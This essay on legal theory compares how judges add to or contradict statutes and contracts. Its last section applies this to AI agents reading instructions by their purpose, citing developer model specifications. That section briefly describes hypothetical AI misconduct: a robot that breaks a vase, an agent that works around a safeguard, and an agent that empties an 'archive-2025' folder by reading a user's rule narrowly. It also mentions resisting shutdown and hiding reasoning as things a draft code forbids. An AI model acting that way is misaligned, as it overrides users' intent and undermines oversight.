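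Finkelstein's test gives surprising answers to that question in the library example. If the notice exists to keep books moving between readers, fining a reader for a book due on a day the library was closed does nothing to serve that purpose. That is an internal failure, so excusing the reader changes the notice. The hospital reader's excuse rests on something external, such as the principle that people should not pay for what they could not help, so it leaves the notice unchanged. Yet the closed library at first seemed a more innocent case than the hospital.

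Her test shows whether the rule-maker should have written the rule differently, which is useful to know, but not whether a reader loses anything. Someone who had reserved the hospital reader's book for day 15 still loses out, even if the notice did not need to be changed.

The answers also depend on how we describe the purpose. If the notice exists to share books fairly among readers, then fairness to someone in hospital is arguably part of the same principle, and the failure becomes internal. Finkelstein admits that her theory needs a system with more than one value, at least for practical purposes, because all failures are internal when every rule serves the same value.

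She still has a good answer to step 1. People often have to obey several rules at once, and it would be odd to say that each rule contains all the others. A driver who breaks a speed limit to get a badly wounded passenger to hospital is not subject to a special speed limit for drivers with wounded passengers. But her answer works only if the other principle already has some standing. A judge who weighs self-defence against the law of murder applies two norms that both bind the court. If the library has never recognised illness as an excuse, the librarian has to introduce the second norm, and someone could reasonably ask on what authority.

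### How a rule can be true with its exceptions unlisted

The philosopher Richard Holton took the second course and tried to say what Hart's "unless" refers to. If it stands for a full list of exceptions, Hart was wrong that nobody could complete the list. If it means "unless there is a reason not to", the rule is trivial. Holton looked for a reading between these two, a clause that refers to other rules without naming them.

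He first defined what it is for one rule, together with some facts, to supersede another. The superseding rule must include all the conditions of the rule it supersedes and at least one more, and the verdicts of the two rules must be incompatible. Then he added a clause to every rule, which he called "That's it". It means that there are no further facts and legal rules that supersede the ones in the present argument. An ordinary legal argument now looks like this:

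1. Jones dishonestly took someone else's property, intending to keep it for good.
2. Anyone who does this, and That's it, is guilty of theft.
3. That's it.
4. Therefore Jones is guilty of theft.

Suppose someone forced Jones to do it. A second argument can then begin from the same facts, add that Jones acted under duress, and use a more detailed rule:

1. Jones dishonestly took someone else's property, intending to keep it for good.
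2. Jones acted under duress.
3. Anyone who takes property in this way under duress, and That's it, is not guilty of theft.
4. That's it.
5. Therefore Jones is not guilty of theft.

The rules in the two arguments do not contradict each other. Suppose F stands for the ordinary conditions of theft, D for duress, G for guilt, and T₁ and T₂ for "That's it" as applied to the first and second arguments. The first rule is (F and T₁) → G, and the second is (F and D and T₂) → not-G. When Jones has acted under duress and the law recognises that excuse, T₁ is false. The first rule remains true but yields no verdict, because one of its conditions is not met. The second rule then determines the verdict, unless something supersedes it.

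Holton could now explain how such rules bind. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Hart's claim implies that however detailed a rule becomes, we can always think of another valid argument that would supersede the one based on that rule. Jones might have acted under duress, or might have had an easy way to escape the threat, or might not have known about the escape. But imagined facts don't affect an actual case. If nobody forced Jones and no other excuse applies, no sound argument supersedes the original one, and Jones is guilty.

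The drawback is that nobody can check whether "That's it" is true against a complete list of exceptions. The logician John Horty raised this objection to similar proposals. Holton accepted that his rules do not give judges a mechanical way to reach decisions. He thought their main use was to justify a decision to others afterwards, which does not require certainty. *Exceptions and Supersession*, a later article on his proposal, finds it unsatisfactory as a way of combining universal rules with exceptions, but the proposal does at least show that the two need not be inconsistent.

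### Where the change goes

Whether Holton has saved the distinction between supplementing a rule and contradicting it depends on where superseding rules come from. One might believe that in morality they exist before anyone notices them. On that view, someone who breaks a promise in order to help a patient has discovered an exception without changing the rules. It is harder to say this about law if, as Hart thought, people make it, because at any moment they have made only a limited number of rules, which an observer could in principle write down in full.

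Holton replied that a judge, unlike the observer, is making a decision that will become part of the law. Suppose no court has ever dealt with a thief who acted under duress. When a judge distinguishes the case by pointing to a feature that sets it apart from earlier ones, her decision creates the rule about duress, and at that moment "That's it" is false in the argument against Jones.

Holton's answer to step 4 of the argument from exceptions is ingenious. The rule about theft keeps the same wording and is true throughout. But before the decision no rule about duress existed, so an observer would have had to conclude that Jones was guilty, and after it he was not. Holton's logic puts this change in the premise that nothing supersedes the rule, not in the rule itself. He is open about this and describes the judge as making a new legal rule. So a critic who cares about results can make the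 same complaint by asking who may make "That's it" false.

A worse difficulty is that a judge who can always make a superseding rule is never bound by anything. Higher rules about when to distinguish cases would not help, because they would contain "That's it" clauses too. Holton thought the limits on judges come from their attitudes to what counts as a legitimate distinction, and that these attitudes exist before any rule describes them. His evidence was the House of Lords, which ruled in 1898 that its precedents bound it and reversed that ruling in 1966. A court that didn't already respect precedent would have had no reason to follow the 1898 decision. He compared both rulings to personal resolutions, which strengthen an intention someone already has.

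That is plausible for senior judges, who publish their reasons and have to face their colleagues. It makes a rule's force depend on the habits of the people who apply it, which brings Holton closer to Schauer than one might expect. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects Hart's claim that legal rules are necessarily defeasible. According to *The Logic of Legal Requirements* (2012), he regarded defeasibility as "a characteristic of how some decision-making system will choose to treat its rules". German courts, for instance, openly narrow statutes with exceptions that are not in the text, but a legal system could forbid its judges to do this.

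Schauer seems right about this. Two libraries could put up the same notice, even if one has a settled practice of excusing illness and the other never excuses anyone. The notice would be defeasible in the first library and strict in the second. Determining whether an unstated exception belongs to the rule therefore requires looking at the practice around the rule as well as its words.

### Expansion and revision

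In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson distinguish two ways of adding a sentence to a body of beliefs or rules. They represent the body as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from it. Expansion adds a new sentence, A, and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. In symbols, K + A = Cn(K ∪ {A}), where Cn stands for "all the consequences of". Revision, written K * A, also adds A, but if A conflicts with K, it removes enough of K to keep the result consistent. If there is no conflict, revision is the same as expansion.

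This suggests that a supplement is an addition that requires only expansion, while a contradiction forces us to give something up. The distinction works well as long as the rules are strict, because in ordinary logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. If the notice means that every book returned after day 14 is late, the hospital reader's book is late. A librarian who adds that it is not late has to give up the claim that every such book is late.

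Defeasible rules behave differently. Suppose the notice means that a book returned after day 14 is normally late, and suppose a more specific rule takes priority over a general one. The table shows what can be concluded as the librarian learns more and then adds a norm.

| What the librarian has to go on | If the notice is strict | If the notice is defeasible |
|---|---|---|
| The notice, and the fact that the book came back on day 40 | Late | Late |
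| Also the fact that the reader was in hospital on day 14 | Late | Late, since no norm mentions hospital |
| Also a new norm: books are normally not late if the reader was in hospital on the due date | Both late and not late, so something has to go | Not late, and the notice is untouched |

An addition can be consistent with the text of a rule and still remove a conclusion that the rule supported. In the last row of the defeasible column, the librarian has only added sentences, and all the sentences, old and new, are consistent with one another. But the conclusion that the book is late no longer follows.

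Whether the librarian has expanded or revised K depends on what K contains. If it contains only the notice, the facts and the new norm, the librarian has expanded it. If it also contains the conclusions that people draw from the notice, just as Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's definition requires it to contain its consequences in ordinary logic, the librarian has revised it by giving up one of those conclusions. The wording of the notice is the same in both cases, but the answer for the person waiting for the book has changed.

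The order of events also matters. The norm about hospital stays came last, so the librarian made it. If it had been among the library's rules from the start, the conclusion would have changed as soon as the librarian learned where the reader had been, without anyone making a new norm. The person waiting could also have found out about the exception beforehand.

Defeasible rules therefore resolve only part of the dilemma. A library committee that adopts one accepts in advance that some of the rule's results will be set aside, so an exception for illness need not contradict what the committee decided. But the committee may not have agreed to let the librarian choose the exceptions. It may want doubtful cases brought to it, much as Aquinas wanted people to take them to the ruler.

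## Tests courts use to separate adding to a text from rewriting it

Parliament, unlike a library committee, can't easily ask to see doubtful cases before anyone decides them, because judges have to decide the dispute in front of them and an amending Act usually comes too late to help the parties. In the early 1950s English judges quarrelled over whether they should fill the gaps in Acts themselves.

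The quarrel arose from *Magor and St Mellons Rural District Council v Newport Corporation* (1950). Newport had expanded into the surrounding countryside and owed a rural council compensation for lost tax revenue. But that council merged with another at the same time to form Magor and St Mellons, which claimed the money. As Rose (2024) explains in *When Homer nods*, most of the Court of Appeal held that the new council could inherit only what its predecessor had been owed. That was compensation for the instant between the boundary change and the merger, so it amounted to nothing.

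Lord Justice Denning dissented because he thought it obvious that nobody had merged two poor districts in order to let a rich neighbour off its debt. He said judges should carry out Parliament's intention by "filling in the gaps" and making an Act workable, rather than pick its language apart. In a case the year before, he had proposed a test much like Aristotle's. He said a judge who finds a crease in an Act should ask how its makers would have straightened it and do the same, without altering the material.

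The House of Lords sided with the majority when *Magor* reached it in 1951. Lord Simonds called Denning's approach "a naked usurpation of the legislative function under the thin disguise of interpretation", and said that even if the Act had a gap, the remedy was an amending Act. His objection applies even if Denning's addition contradicted nothing in the Act, because on Simonds's view supplementing an Act is also Parliament's job.

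The two judges may have meant different things by "gap". *The Treatment of Statutes by Lord Denning* (1959) distinguishes a linguistic gap, where it is unclear whether the words apply to a case, from a legislative gap, where the Act has no rule for it. The article suggests that Denning meant linguistic gaps and Simonds took him to mean legislative ones. In 1958 Denning said that judges had no right to fill gaps they supposed to exist in an Act, and he cited Simonds's criticism. That statement makes the two men sound closer than they were in 1950. The difficulty in *Magor* was that one of the councils had disappeared, and it is hard to see which ambiguous word Denning was clarifying. The article also reports Geoffrey Marshall's sceptical comment that one can darn a hole without altering the material.

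### Correcting Parliament's mistakes

English courts later settled on a narrower power. In *Jones v Wrotham Park Settled Estates* (1979), Lord Diplock said that a court could read missing words into an Act if it met three conditions:

1. The court can tell from the Act as a whole precisely what problem Parliament wanted to cure.
2. The drafter and Parliament overlooked something that they had to deal with in order to cure it.
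3. The court can say with certainty what words they would have added if somebody had pointed out the omission.

If the third condition fails, he said, the court has crossed the boundary between interpreting and legislating.

That condition became slightly easier to meet after the House of Lords decided *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution (A Firm)* (2000). The claimants sued over a lost consignment of nickel, and one defendant asked the court to halt the lawsuit because the parties had agreed to arbitrate in the Netherlands. The judge refused. The defendant wanted to appeal, but the Arbitration Act 1996 had amended the general rules on appeals. Read literally, the amendment abolished appeals from every decision under Part I of the Act unless the section governing the decision mentioned appeals, and the section on halting lawsuits did not.

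Lord Nicholls admitted that this argument was unanswerable if one read the amendment literally and in isolation, but he had no doubt that the drafter had made a mistake. The amendment was in a schedule of 62 paragraphs, all supposed to make only changes that followed from the new Act. Where the drafter did want to restrict appeals, he did so openly, section by section. None of the reports and consultation papers that led to the Act had suggested removing this right of appeal. Nicholls therefore read the amendment as covering only decisions under those sections that dealt with appeals, and the defendant kept its right.

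He restated Diplock's conditions. A court must be "abundantly sure" of the Act's purpose, of the mistake, and of the substance of what Parliament would have enacted instead, but it no longer has to know the exact words. Even then, it may have to leave the text unchanged if the correction would be too big, or if the Act imposes punishments and so calls for a strict reading.

The correction in *Inco* passes the purpose test but contradicts the text under the other two. It changed the outcome of the case, and no court could obey both the literal amendment, which forbade it to hear the appeal, and the corrected one, which required it to. English judges do not treat passing the purpose test as enough. They also ask whether Parliament chose the literal result and whether there is only one way to correct it. The last question matters because a judge who picks one of several possible corrections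 is making a choice that belonged to Parliament, even if all of them would serve the Act's purpose.

Unlike Finkelstein's test, these conditions match the first impression that excusing the reader at the locked door is more innocent than excusing the reader in hospital. If the library is closed on day 14, the committee probably overlooked the possibility, and the obvious repair is to accept the book on the next open day. If the reader is in hospital, the committee might have extended the deadline until discharge, allowed one extra week, waived only the fine or expected the reader to send a friend. The librarian can't be sure which, so the third condition fails.

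Judges have applied the conditions to some very technical mistakes. In *Pollen Estates v HMRC* (2013), which Rose describes, a tax relief applied when the "purchaser" of land was a charity, but the Act did not provide for a charity buying jointly with someone else. The Court of Appeal read in the words "to the extent that the purchaser is a charity", which exempted the charity's share.

A good purpose was not enough for the taxpayers to win in *HMRC v McQuillan* (2017). The McQuillans had built up a sandwich business in Belfast and sold their shares. They wanted a tax relief for entrepreneurs, which required them to hold at least 5% of the company's "ordinary share capital". Relatives had converted a loan into shares with no votes or dividends, and if those shares counted, the couple held too little. Rose, one of the judges, accepts that the result might seem unfair. But the relief borrowed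 its definition of share capital from another Act, and changing the definition for the McQuillans would have changed it throughout the tax code. A correction that is obvious in one case can cause problems in others that are not before the court.

In November 2025 the First-tier Tribunal decided *Cascade Care Limited v The Commissioners For HMRC* (2025), which concerned an outdated list. Welfare services are exempt from VAT, a sales tax, if the state regulates the provider under an "Act". A 2002 definition lists the legislatures whose Acts count, including those of Scotland and Northern Ireland but not Wales. A Welsh Act has regulated care homes in Wales since 2018, so Cascade, a care company, argued that its Welsh services were taxable. The tax authority replied that the omission was a plain drafting error, that the definition should be read in light of later events, and that European VAT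 law also supported including Wales. The tribunal dismissed Cascade's appeal.

It is hard to call the list a drafting error, because the Welsh assembly had no power to pass Acts in 2002, so the drafter had left nothing out. The argument from later events relies on Lord Wilberforce, who said in 1981 that courts may sometimes extend an Act to new facts of the same kind. But in the same passage he said that "they cannot fill gaps" by asking what Parliament would have done about a case it had not contemplated. The tax authority's written argument quoted only the passage's first two sentences, and the judge set out the rest.

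In English law, a judge may ask Aristotle's question, what the lawmaker would have said, when Parliament tried to do something and made a mistake, but not when it never thought about the case. She can therefore sometimes reverse an answer that the words of an Act give, but she can't supply one where the Act has none, which is not what the term "gap-filling" suggests. In practice this is less restrictive than it sounds, since broad words can often be read to cover new facts.

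The Human Rights Act 1998 gives judges a wider power, requiring them to read legislation, as far as possible, in a way that respects certain rights. Rose used this power in 2017 for two adopted children who wanted to inherit under the will of Henry Hand, who had died in 1947. The law in 1947 did not count adopted children as a man's "children", and later Acts had kept that rule for old wills. Rose read the Adoption Act 1976 so that the rule did not stop them inheriting. A judge using this power must not go against the "grain" of an Act, which is a version of the purpose test. The grain of the 1976 Act was to treat adopted children like any others.

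The American judge Antonin Scalia thought that tests of this kind do not restrain judges, because a judge can usually find a purpose that supports the result she wants. Sales (2025), in *The Significance of Purpose in Purposive Construction of Legislation*, accepts that British judges should answer this objection. He replies that they follow a method in which they start from the words, look at the rest of the Act and earlier law, and give outside documents such as official reports only a secondary role.

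That narrows the choice of purposes but doesn't always leave just one. In *Akbars Restaurant (Middlesborough) Limited v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a UK Supreme Court case, a restaurant faced a £15,000 penalty for employing a man with no right to work. The law required the penalty notice to state why the government thought the employer was liable, but the notice listed every possible ground without choosing one. The government argued that a technical objection should not frustrate the purpose of discouraging illegal work. Sales, who wrote the judgment, replied that Parliament must also be taken to want people to know why the state is penalising them. Both purposes are plausible, and they favour different readings of the same sentence.

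### Open and concealed gaps in German law

According to *Legal Methodology in Germany* (Zimmermann, 2022), the prevailing view among German lawyers is that interpretation ends where the possible meaning of the words ends. Judges may go further, but they are then developing the law and need a justification. English lawyers mostly do without this distinction between interpreting the law and developing it.

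Courts usually justify adding to a statute by finding a gap, which German lawyers define as an unintended incompleteness. The word "unintended" accounts for the argument from silence. If the legislature left a case out on purpose, it has already decided that case, and there is no gap to fill.

Gaps are either open or concealed. A gap is open when the statute's wording does not cover a case but its plan requires a rule for it. If the library starts lending films and its notice mentions only books, a German lawyer would apply the 14 days to films by analogy. In a concealed gap, the wording covers a case for which the plan requires an exception, such as that of the reader who finds the library locked. The judge then narrows the rule to fit its purpose, which is called teleological reduction.

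A standard example is section 181 of the German Civil Code, which forbids an agent to make a contract with himself on behalf of the person he represents, since he might favour himself. It has two exceptions, for agents who have permission and for transactions that only carry out an existing duty. Parents who give something to a small child fall under the ban, because they act both as givers and as the child's representatives. In 1972 the Federal Court of Justice decided that the ban does not apply if the transaction brings the represented person nothing but a legal advantage. The judges thus added a third exception to a list of two, which is what Cicero warned against in his argument about the treaties.

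It is odd to call this a concealed gap, because the section gave an answer about the gift and the judges thought it was the wrong one. In Alchourrón and Bulygin's terms it is an axiological gap, a solution that somebody finds unsatisfactory. German lawyers would reply that a judge's dislike of the result is not enough, because the statute's own plan must require the exception. This requirement constrains judges if one can identify the plan without relying on their preferences. On the outcome test, though, filling a concealed gap always contradicts the statute.

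German law has also had gaps in a much plainer sense. The 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, gave men and women equal rights, and much of the old marriage and family law lapsed in March 1953 because it violated this guarantee. Judges still had to decide family disputes. They could hardly contradict provisions that were no longer in force, but they were expected to make their decisions fit the rest of the legal system.

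### The Soraya case

Lawyers call a decision *praeter legem* if it goes beyond what a statute says and *contra legem* if it goes against it. Some German lawyers add a third label, *extra legem*, for decisions that go beyond the plan of the statute but stay within the principles of the law as a whole. Judges may decide *praeter legem* and, on most views, *extra legem*, but they are not supposed to decide *contra legem* except in emergencies.

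The most famous dispute about these labels concerns compensation for non-financial harm. Section 253 of the Civil Code, in force since 1900, allowed it only in cases specified by statute, which did not include damage to privacy or reputation. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice nevertheless awarded money to an amateur show rider whose photograph had appeared without his consent in an advertisement for a sexual tonic. The court first relied on an analogy with a provision on loss of liberty, and later directly on the Basic Law's protection of human dignity and personality.

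Soraya Esfandiary-Bakhtiari, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, won damages in the same way after a magazine printed an invented interview with her. The publisher complained that the courts had ignored the Code, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in 1973. It held that judges may have to bring out values that belong to the constitutional order, even if the statutes express them imperfectly or not at all.

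Many German lawyers approve of the result and reasonably call it *praeter legem*. The Basic Law ranks above the Civil Code and came half a century later, so the Code's drafters could not have considered the values it protects when they listed the exceptions. The courts did not change that list, and section 253 still excluded claims for ordinary disappointments. On this view, the judges developed a remedy that the constitution required and the Code lacked.

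Zimmermann thinks the label is misleading. From the point of view of the legislature that enacted section 253, he writes, "a more spectacular instance of adjudication *contra legem* is scarcely conceivable". He also objects that lawyers justify such decisions with phrases like "the nature of things" and "general principles of law", which tend to conceal how extraordinary it is for a court to correct a statute. He distrusts the popular German method of asking what purpose a statute can reasonably have today, regardless of what its makers thought. Historians can investigate what a legislature wanted in 1900, but a purpose not tied to any lawmaker can easily be the interpreter's own.

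He does not conclude that the judges were wrong, but he wants them to admit that what they are deciding differs from what the legislature decided, and then to justify the difference. They might show that the legislature relied on a mistaken assumption, that new problems have arisen, or that social attitudes have changed.

Zimmermann's argument is stronger, mainly because of the word "only" in section 253. The section ruled out money for unmentioned cases, and privacy was one of them. That makes it a closure rule, and a court that adds a case to a closed list without authority contradicts the list. The Basic Law may well have supplied that authority, but if so, the higher law overrode the Code, which had not left the question open.

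An English court has handled almost the same problem in the way Zimmermann recommends. In *Vidal-Hall v Google*, which Rose discusses, users of Apple computers sought compensation for distress after Google collected information about their browsing. The Data Protection Act 1998 allowed such claims only if the person had also lost money, a limit that European law did not have. The Court of Appeal refused to interpret the limit away because Parliament had plainly chosen it. Instead, the court disapplied the limit because it conflicted with a fundamental right under European law. The claimants could therefore sue for distress alone, and the court did not have to give the Act a meaning its words did not support.

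### What "against the statute" means

Part of the trouble with *Soraya* is that German lawyers disagree on what *contra legem* means. Zimmermann reports at least four definitions: going against a statute's clear wording, its wording and meaning together, the historical lawmaker's intention where the rule can still bear it, or the statute's reason. Applying each definition to three of the decisions above shows that the choice matters.

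| Sense of *contra legem* | Allowing the appeal in *Inco* | Exempting a parent's gift from section 181 | Awarding damages to Soraya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the clear wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Against the wording and the meaning together | No, if meaning includes purpose | No, if meaning includes purpose | Yes |
| Against the historical lawmaker's intention | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Against the reason of the statute | No | No | Yes on the reasons of 1900, arguable on a modern view |

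The first sense is too broad because it would make every teleological reduction illegitimate, and German courts use that technique routinely. The fourth is equivalent to the purpose test, and *Soraya* passes it if an interpreter may update the purpose. The drafters of the Code thought it unseemly to put a price on a person's honour. Someone who replaces that concern with a modern aim, such as keeping trivial claims out of court, can say that the decision respects section 253.

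The Constitutional Court has not settled the matter. In 2009, three of its judges dissented from a decision about whether a criminal court could correct the trial record after the defendant had appealed. They accused the majority of failing to appreciate the constitutional limits on judge-made law.

Some writers also accept that courts may decide *contra legem* in an emergency. Their usual example is the Imperial Court's decision in November 1923 to let creditors claim revalued sums, when hyperinflation had made the mark almost worthless and debtors could pay off old loans with it. The other recognised exception, for grossly immoral statutes, owes much to the experience of the Nazi period. The Austrian scholar Franz Bydlinski called such breaches of the law "at least a minor revolution", and most writers who allow them want them to be very rare.

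A more radical objection, made by Thilo Kuntz and reported by Zimmermann, is that the possible meaning of a rule's words doesn't exist before anyone interprets them. Kuntz argues that words have no fixed meanings that a reader could consult in advance to see where interpretation must stop. In his view, readers find out what a rule can mean only by looking at its history, its place in the statute and its purpose. The limit of possible meaning is where that process ends, so readers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kuntz still recognises illegitimate law-making, which for him is whatever lies beyond the limit once the process is complete.

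Sales holds a similar view, taken from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that words get their sense from how people use them in a particular setting. One of Sales's examples is a provision of the Human Rights Act under which a court may stop a newspaper from publishing before trial only if the claimant is "likely" to win. "Likely" can mean anything from "more probably than not" to "may well", and the House of Lords chose among these meanings by asking what had worried Parliament.

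The argument works well for words like "likely", but it is less persuasive as a general claim because some readings seem to be excluded from the start. A reader can tell that day 40 is not within 14 days without studying the library's history. Kuntz could answer that we see this at once only because we share so much background about libraries and calendars, and that a different setting could change it, as when "14 days" means 14 days on which the library is open. That is a fair reply, but it implies that in most ordinary cases the shared background rules out readings much as a fixed meaning would.

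His view also implies that a judge who has used the accepted methods can't have gone too far, because it places the limit of a rule wherever proper interpretation ends up. A critic would have to show that she used the methods badly, and couldn't simply point to the text. This would often be hard, since Zimmermann finds no agreed order of priority among the methods. That may be why German lawyers keep the distinction between interpreting and developing the law, even though many admit that there is no sharp line between the two. The distinction obliges a judge who departs from the ordinary meaning to say so.

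### Adding to a code and to a contract in the United States

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings that American states have enacted with some variations, has one express rule about supplementing the Code itself and another about supplementing written contracts.

Under section 1-103, the principles of law and equity supplement the Code unless its particular provisions displace them. The section lists fraud, mistake, duress and estoppel among these principles. A seller who lies about a machine can therefore face a claim for fraud, even though the Code has no complete set of rules on fraud. Unlike Denning, an American judge who supplements the Code in this way can cite the legislature's permission.

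Section 1-103 lets outside principles supplement the Code but doesn't settle when a provision displaces one. Under its official comment, these principles may supplement the Code's provisions but may not supplant them or their purposes and policies. This is a purpose test, and American courts have disagreed about how to apply it to a problem much like that of part performance. The Code requires a signed writing for sales of goods above a certain price, with some listed exceptions. In *Warder & Lee Elevator v. Britten* (1979), an Iowa farmer agreed orally to sell grain to a dealer, then backed out when the price rose. The dealer had already resold the grain. Iowa's Supreme Court held the farmer to his promise because section 1-103 preserved estoppel and nothing in the writing requirement displaced it. A Kentucky court decided the opposite that same year in *C.G. Campbell & Son v. Comdeq*. The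 writing requirement applies "except as otherwise provided in this section", and the Kentucky judges took this to mean that the listed exceptions were the only ones.

The Kentucky court reads the list as closed, much as Zimmermann reads section 253. The Iowa court can reply that the legislature also wrote section 1-103, and that it would be strange to preserve estoppel by name and then exclude it from one of the places where people most need it. Both readings fit the words. A test that forbids supplanting the Code's purposes doesn't settle which is right, since those purposes include both written evidence and honest dealing.

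Section 2-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies when the parties to a sale have put their final terms in writing. Neither party may contradict those terms with evidence of an earlier agreement, or of an oral one made at the same time. Either may prove "consistent additional terms", unless the court finds that the parties meant the writing to be complete and exclusive. If the court doesn't find that, it must still decide whether the extra term is consistent with the writing.

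*Hunt Foods v. Doliner* (1966) answered the second question generously. Hunt Foods was negotiating to buy a can company in which George Doliner and his family held most of the shares. When the talks paused, Hunt worried that Doliner would use its offer to attract a higher bid, so it got him to sign an option letting it buy the family's shares at a fixed price. The talks later failed and Hunt used the option. Doliner said they had agreed orally that Hunt could use it only if he looked for other buyers, a condition that was not in the written option.

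A New York appeal court let Doliner try to prove a condition on the option that was not in the writing. The court said that a term must "contradict or negate" a term of the writing to be inconsistent with it, and that a condition on the option does neither. The condition's implausibility was not enough to exclude it.

This comes close to the compliance test and has the same weakness. An option that Hunt could use whenever it liked and one it could use only after a rival bid lead to opposite conclusions about what happened. If only outright negation counts as contradiction, Doliner could prove an agreement that left Hunt with an option it could almost never use, though not one that left it with no option at all.

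A Maryland court rejected the New York test in *Snyder v. Herbert Greenbaum & Associates* (1977). The buyers had ordered carpet for an apartment complex, then cancelled, and wanted to show there was an understanding that they could cancel freely. The writing did not mention cancellation, so the New York test would probably have treated this understanding as a consistent addition. The Maryland court held that a term is inconsistent if there is an "absence of reasonable harmony" between it and the language and obligations of the contract. By that standard, a right to cancel at will is inconsistent with a promise to buy.

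The Maryland approach deals better with permissions. A permission to cancel, like a notice letting readers keep books as long as they like, negates no particular sentence but defeats the point of the text. The test is vague, however, because most useful additions are in some tension with the text. Alaska's Supreme Court adopted it in *Alaska Northern Development v. Alyeska Pipeline* (1983) and applied it fairly strictly. The writing in that case made a sale subject to the approval of an owners' committee, and the buyer claimed that the committee had agreed to consider only the price. The court treated this as inconsistent with the writing, which set no limit on the committee's power, and by that reasoning Doliner would have lost.

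### Where the three systems differ

None of these systems relies on the outcome test. Every decision described here that allowed an addition also changed somebody's position, and if that were enough to rule out an addition, judges could hardly supplement anything. The systems differ on what an addition must respect.

| Rule or method | Test it comes closest to | Further requirements | What remains unsettled |
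|---|---|---|---|
| England: *Inco* | Purpose | A plain mistake, and certainty about the substance of the repair | Events after the Act, and mistakes with several possible repairs |
| Germany: filling gaps | Purpose | The incompleteness must be unintended | Whether the original purpose or a present-day one counts |
| United States: section 1-103 | Purpose | No particular provision displaces the principle | Whether a list of exceptions excludes others |
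| United States: section 2-202 in *Hunt* | Compliance | The writing is not complete and exclusive | Conditions that leave a term standing but nearly useless |
| United States: section 2-202 in *Snyder* | Purpose, loosely | The same | How much friction is too much |

The American contract cases are easier than the others in one respect, because the parties wrote the text themselves and the question is whether they also agreed to something else. If Doliner's story was true, the same people agreed to both the option and his condition, so enforcing the condition overrode nobody. That is rarely true when a judge adds an exception to an Act. A court therefore has some reason to be more willing to add terms to contracts than to statutes, though it also has to worry that a party like Doliner made the story up.

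An English judge would probably refuse to add an excuse for the reader who was in hospital on day 14, because the committee could have written an illness exception in several ways. A German judge could find a concealed gap if the notice was part of a plan to share books fairly, and would then have to decide whether the plan covers a reader in hospital. An American judge applying section 2-202 by analogy would ask whether anyone at the library had promised the reader more time. If the librarian had said at the desk that illness would be an excuse, the New York test would admit the promise, but the Alaskan version of the Maryland test might well exclude it as a limit on an unqualified deadline. Both tests would probably exclude the promise if the notice were headed "All the rules for borrowers".

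## How an AI agent is told to read instructions by their purpose

Written contracts leave a great deal out, and the people who sign them rely on custom, law and common sense to supply the rest. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that instructions to AI systems are incomplete in the same way. One of their examples was a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If there is a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't affect its reward. A human worker with an equally short job description would walk around the vase, they argued, because shared norms and legal institutions add terms to the worker's contract. They wanted researchers to build machines that could supply such terms too.

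Today's agents mostly run on language models, which have learned from a great deal of human writing and seldom need to be told not to break a vase. They can think of unstated terms like this one, but it is harder to say which of those terms they may act on. Contract law helps less with this question, because Doliner had to persuade a court that Hunt Foods had agreed to his extra condition, whereas an agent adds a term on its own during a task, and the user may learn of it only from the result.

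### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company expects agents to fill in details that instructions leave out, while keeping side effects under control. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models need good judgment in situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

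OpenAI's new Model Spec warns against two ways of reading an instruction, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody fully anticipated, which is where people most need its abilities. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who asks for help sending an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide after reflection as a decision the user has already made.

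That limits the use of Aristotle's question about what the lawmaker would have said. An OpenAI model may infer what a user would have said, but it is supposed to use the answer mainly to decide what to raise with that user. OpenAI wants its models to read developers' instructions and the Spec itself in the same way.

OpenAI also specifies how easily each of its rules can be overridden. Root-level rules appear only in the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them. A user can override a user-level principle by saying so, and even an implicit sign that the user wants something else is enough to override a guideline. If defeasibility is a choice, as Schauer thought, OpenAI has made that choice explicitly. In October it moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though it may change little in practice,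 because users could already permit many side effects. The move makes sense for side effects on the user's own files, but less sense for those that affect other people.

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should act and why. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices but need not fix them. As with the angry email, the purpose behind the request affects what the model tells the user more than what it does.

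Anthropic is stricter about obstacles. When Claude works on its own for a long time and meets a failed test or a refused permission, it should be especially careful about concluding that a safeguard does not apply to the case at hand. It may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around the safeguard. Concluding that a safeguard does not apply is close to Aquinas's defence of equity, that setting a law's words aside in one case judges only that case. His defence is weaker for a model than for a single person, because many copies of the same model work for many people. If one copy finds an exception obvious, the others probably will too, and the exception then works like a general rule.

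Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) quotes the draft's guiding idea that "people matter more than AI". Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The draft also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft when it came out.

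Microsoft's rule is clearest when an agent knows that another rule stands in its way, but it is less helpful for deciding what that other rule covers. Suppose a user tells an agent not to touch the archive folder, and the agent empties a folder called "archive-2025". The agent has obeyed a narrow reading of the words, but whether it has worked around the rule depends on why the user wanted the archive left alone. Even Microsoft's models would therefore have to read rules partly by their purpose.

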